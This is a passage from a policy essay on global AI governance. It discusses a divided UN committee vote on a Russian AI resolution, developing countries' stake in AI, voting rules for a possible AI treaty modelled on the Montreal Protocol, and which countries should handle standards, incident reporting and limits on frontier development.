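A club of this kind would leave most countries following rules they had not written. They can vote in the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development and includes all 193 UN members. In November 2026 it approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, but the UN's figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183, close to the number of countries that voted on other texts at the meeting.

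The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on the non-military use of AI for development, and supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state-owned outlet Sputnik. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored the draft, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to the Russian site 72news.

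The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Britain complained that the text lacked consensus. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Norway also voted against the draft, two months after its prime minister had helped launch the Call for Control.

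Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work. Sputnik quotes Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, as saying that the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and corporations dictating to them. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in next year's Dialogue.

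The vote is weak evidence that rich countries oppose wider access to AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on that subject with American support, as ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported. The Assembly also set up the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. Opponents this time objected more to the procedure, and probably to the sponsor, than to sharing the technology. But governments that divide this sharply over a recommendation would find it much harder to agree on binding limits. The full General Assembly is due to take up the draft in December.

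### The claim of countries without developers

At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Most of their countries have no frontier developer. Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill told Goldberg that the countries most exposed to AI's effects should help shape decisions about it (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). He added that risks arise in a few laboratories in the United States and China, and also wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions.

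Poor countries are the least able to respond when something goes wrong because they have hardly any incident response teams. However, they are less exposed to some harms. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries.

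Many of these countries want more than safety. When the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. It asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries" and help building their capacity, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that these countries must adapt AI to local languages and institutions but do not need to build the largest models. Adapting AI requires electricity, internet connections and trained people, which a safety treaty would not ordinarily provide. A UN-backed network already has 27 training centres in five regions, according to WAM.

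The Montreal Protocol suggests that the global fund Guterres proposed could be a good bargain for rich countries. Poorer governments would join sooner and be able to keep their promises, and rich countries would get fewer havens and earlier warnings. The money would have to be new, since a country that had to move its few security experts from protecting hospitals and banks to treaty paperwork might end up less safe.

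### What one vote per state leaves out

Giving every state one vote has a drawback for AI. The 129 least populous members of the UN make up two-thirds of its membership but have less than a tenth of the world's people. They could outvote the United States, China and India together. A country without AI developers would lose little at first by voting to ban large training runs or to make other countries share their technology. The countries that had to carry out the decision would probably ignore it or leave the regime.

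An AI treaty could give weight both to the countries that host frontier developers and to those that do not by requiring a majority of each. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The decision then binds all members.

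That would prevent either group from imposing rules on the other, but very few countries host advanced AI developers. If the United States and China were the only two hosts, each could block every decision, as they can in the Security Council. Counting countries that make essential chip equipment or run very large data centres as hosts would enlarge that group and make it less likely that one country could block a decision. The United States might then refuse to join, since it could lose a vote on its own developers.

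### Which countries each task needs

Scientific assessment should include every country. A country that accepts a report on the risks gives up very little, and researchers outside the leading countries may notice failures in languages that developers barely test. In February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Scientific Panel, Newsday reported. The EU, which opposed the Russian draft, has praised the Panel's work.

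A smaller group needs to write the testing standards. A few institutes with access to frontier models and skilled evaluators could draft a standard and revise it every few months, and other countries could adopt it as they adopted the Basel rules. Those other countries should have seats from the beginning, so that the drafters do not give their own countries the kind of advantage the Basel rules gave Turkey over Singapore. A country that cannot test a model itself could accept the results of one that can.

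Incident reporting needs both the countries where developers are based and every country where an agent might do harm. The developers' countries would have the duty to report, so the system could start with a handful of governments and still warn the whole world, provided every country had someone to receive the warning. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its members to keep a contact point open day and night. Staff at Services Australia read its inbox once a day, which would not have met that requirement.

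Limits on developing frontier models should begin with the United States, China and the places that supply advanced chips. If either of the two leading countries stayed out, its developers would be free to go ahead. A UN body would have a gap because Taiwan, whose factories make most of the advanced chips, is not a UN member. The WTO avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a separate customs territory in 2002, a few weeks after China joined.

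The group could not stay small for long. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a training run that now needs 10,000 chips for a month would need only about 55 of the same chips for a month five years later. Many countries could then host such a run, so the first members would have to use those five years to bring the others in, by offering money as well as restricting trade.
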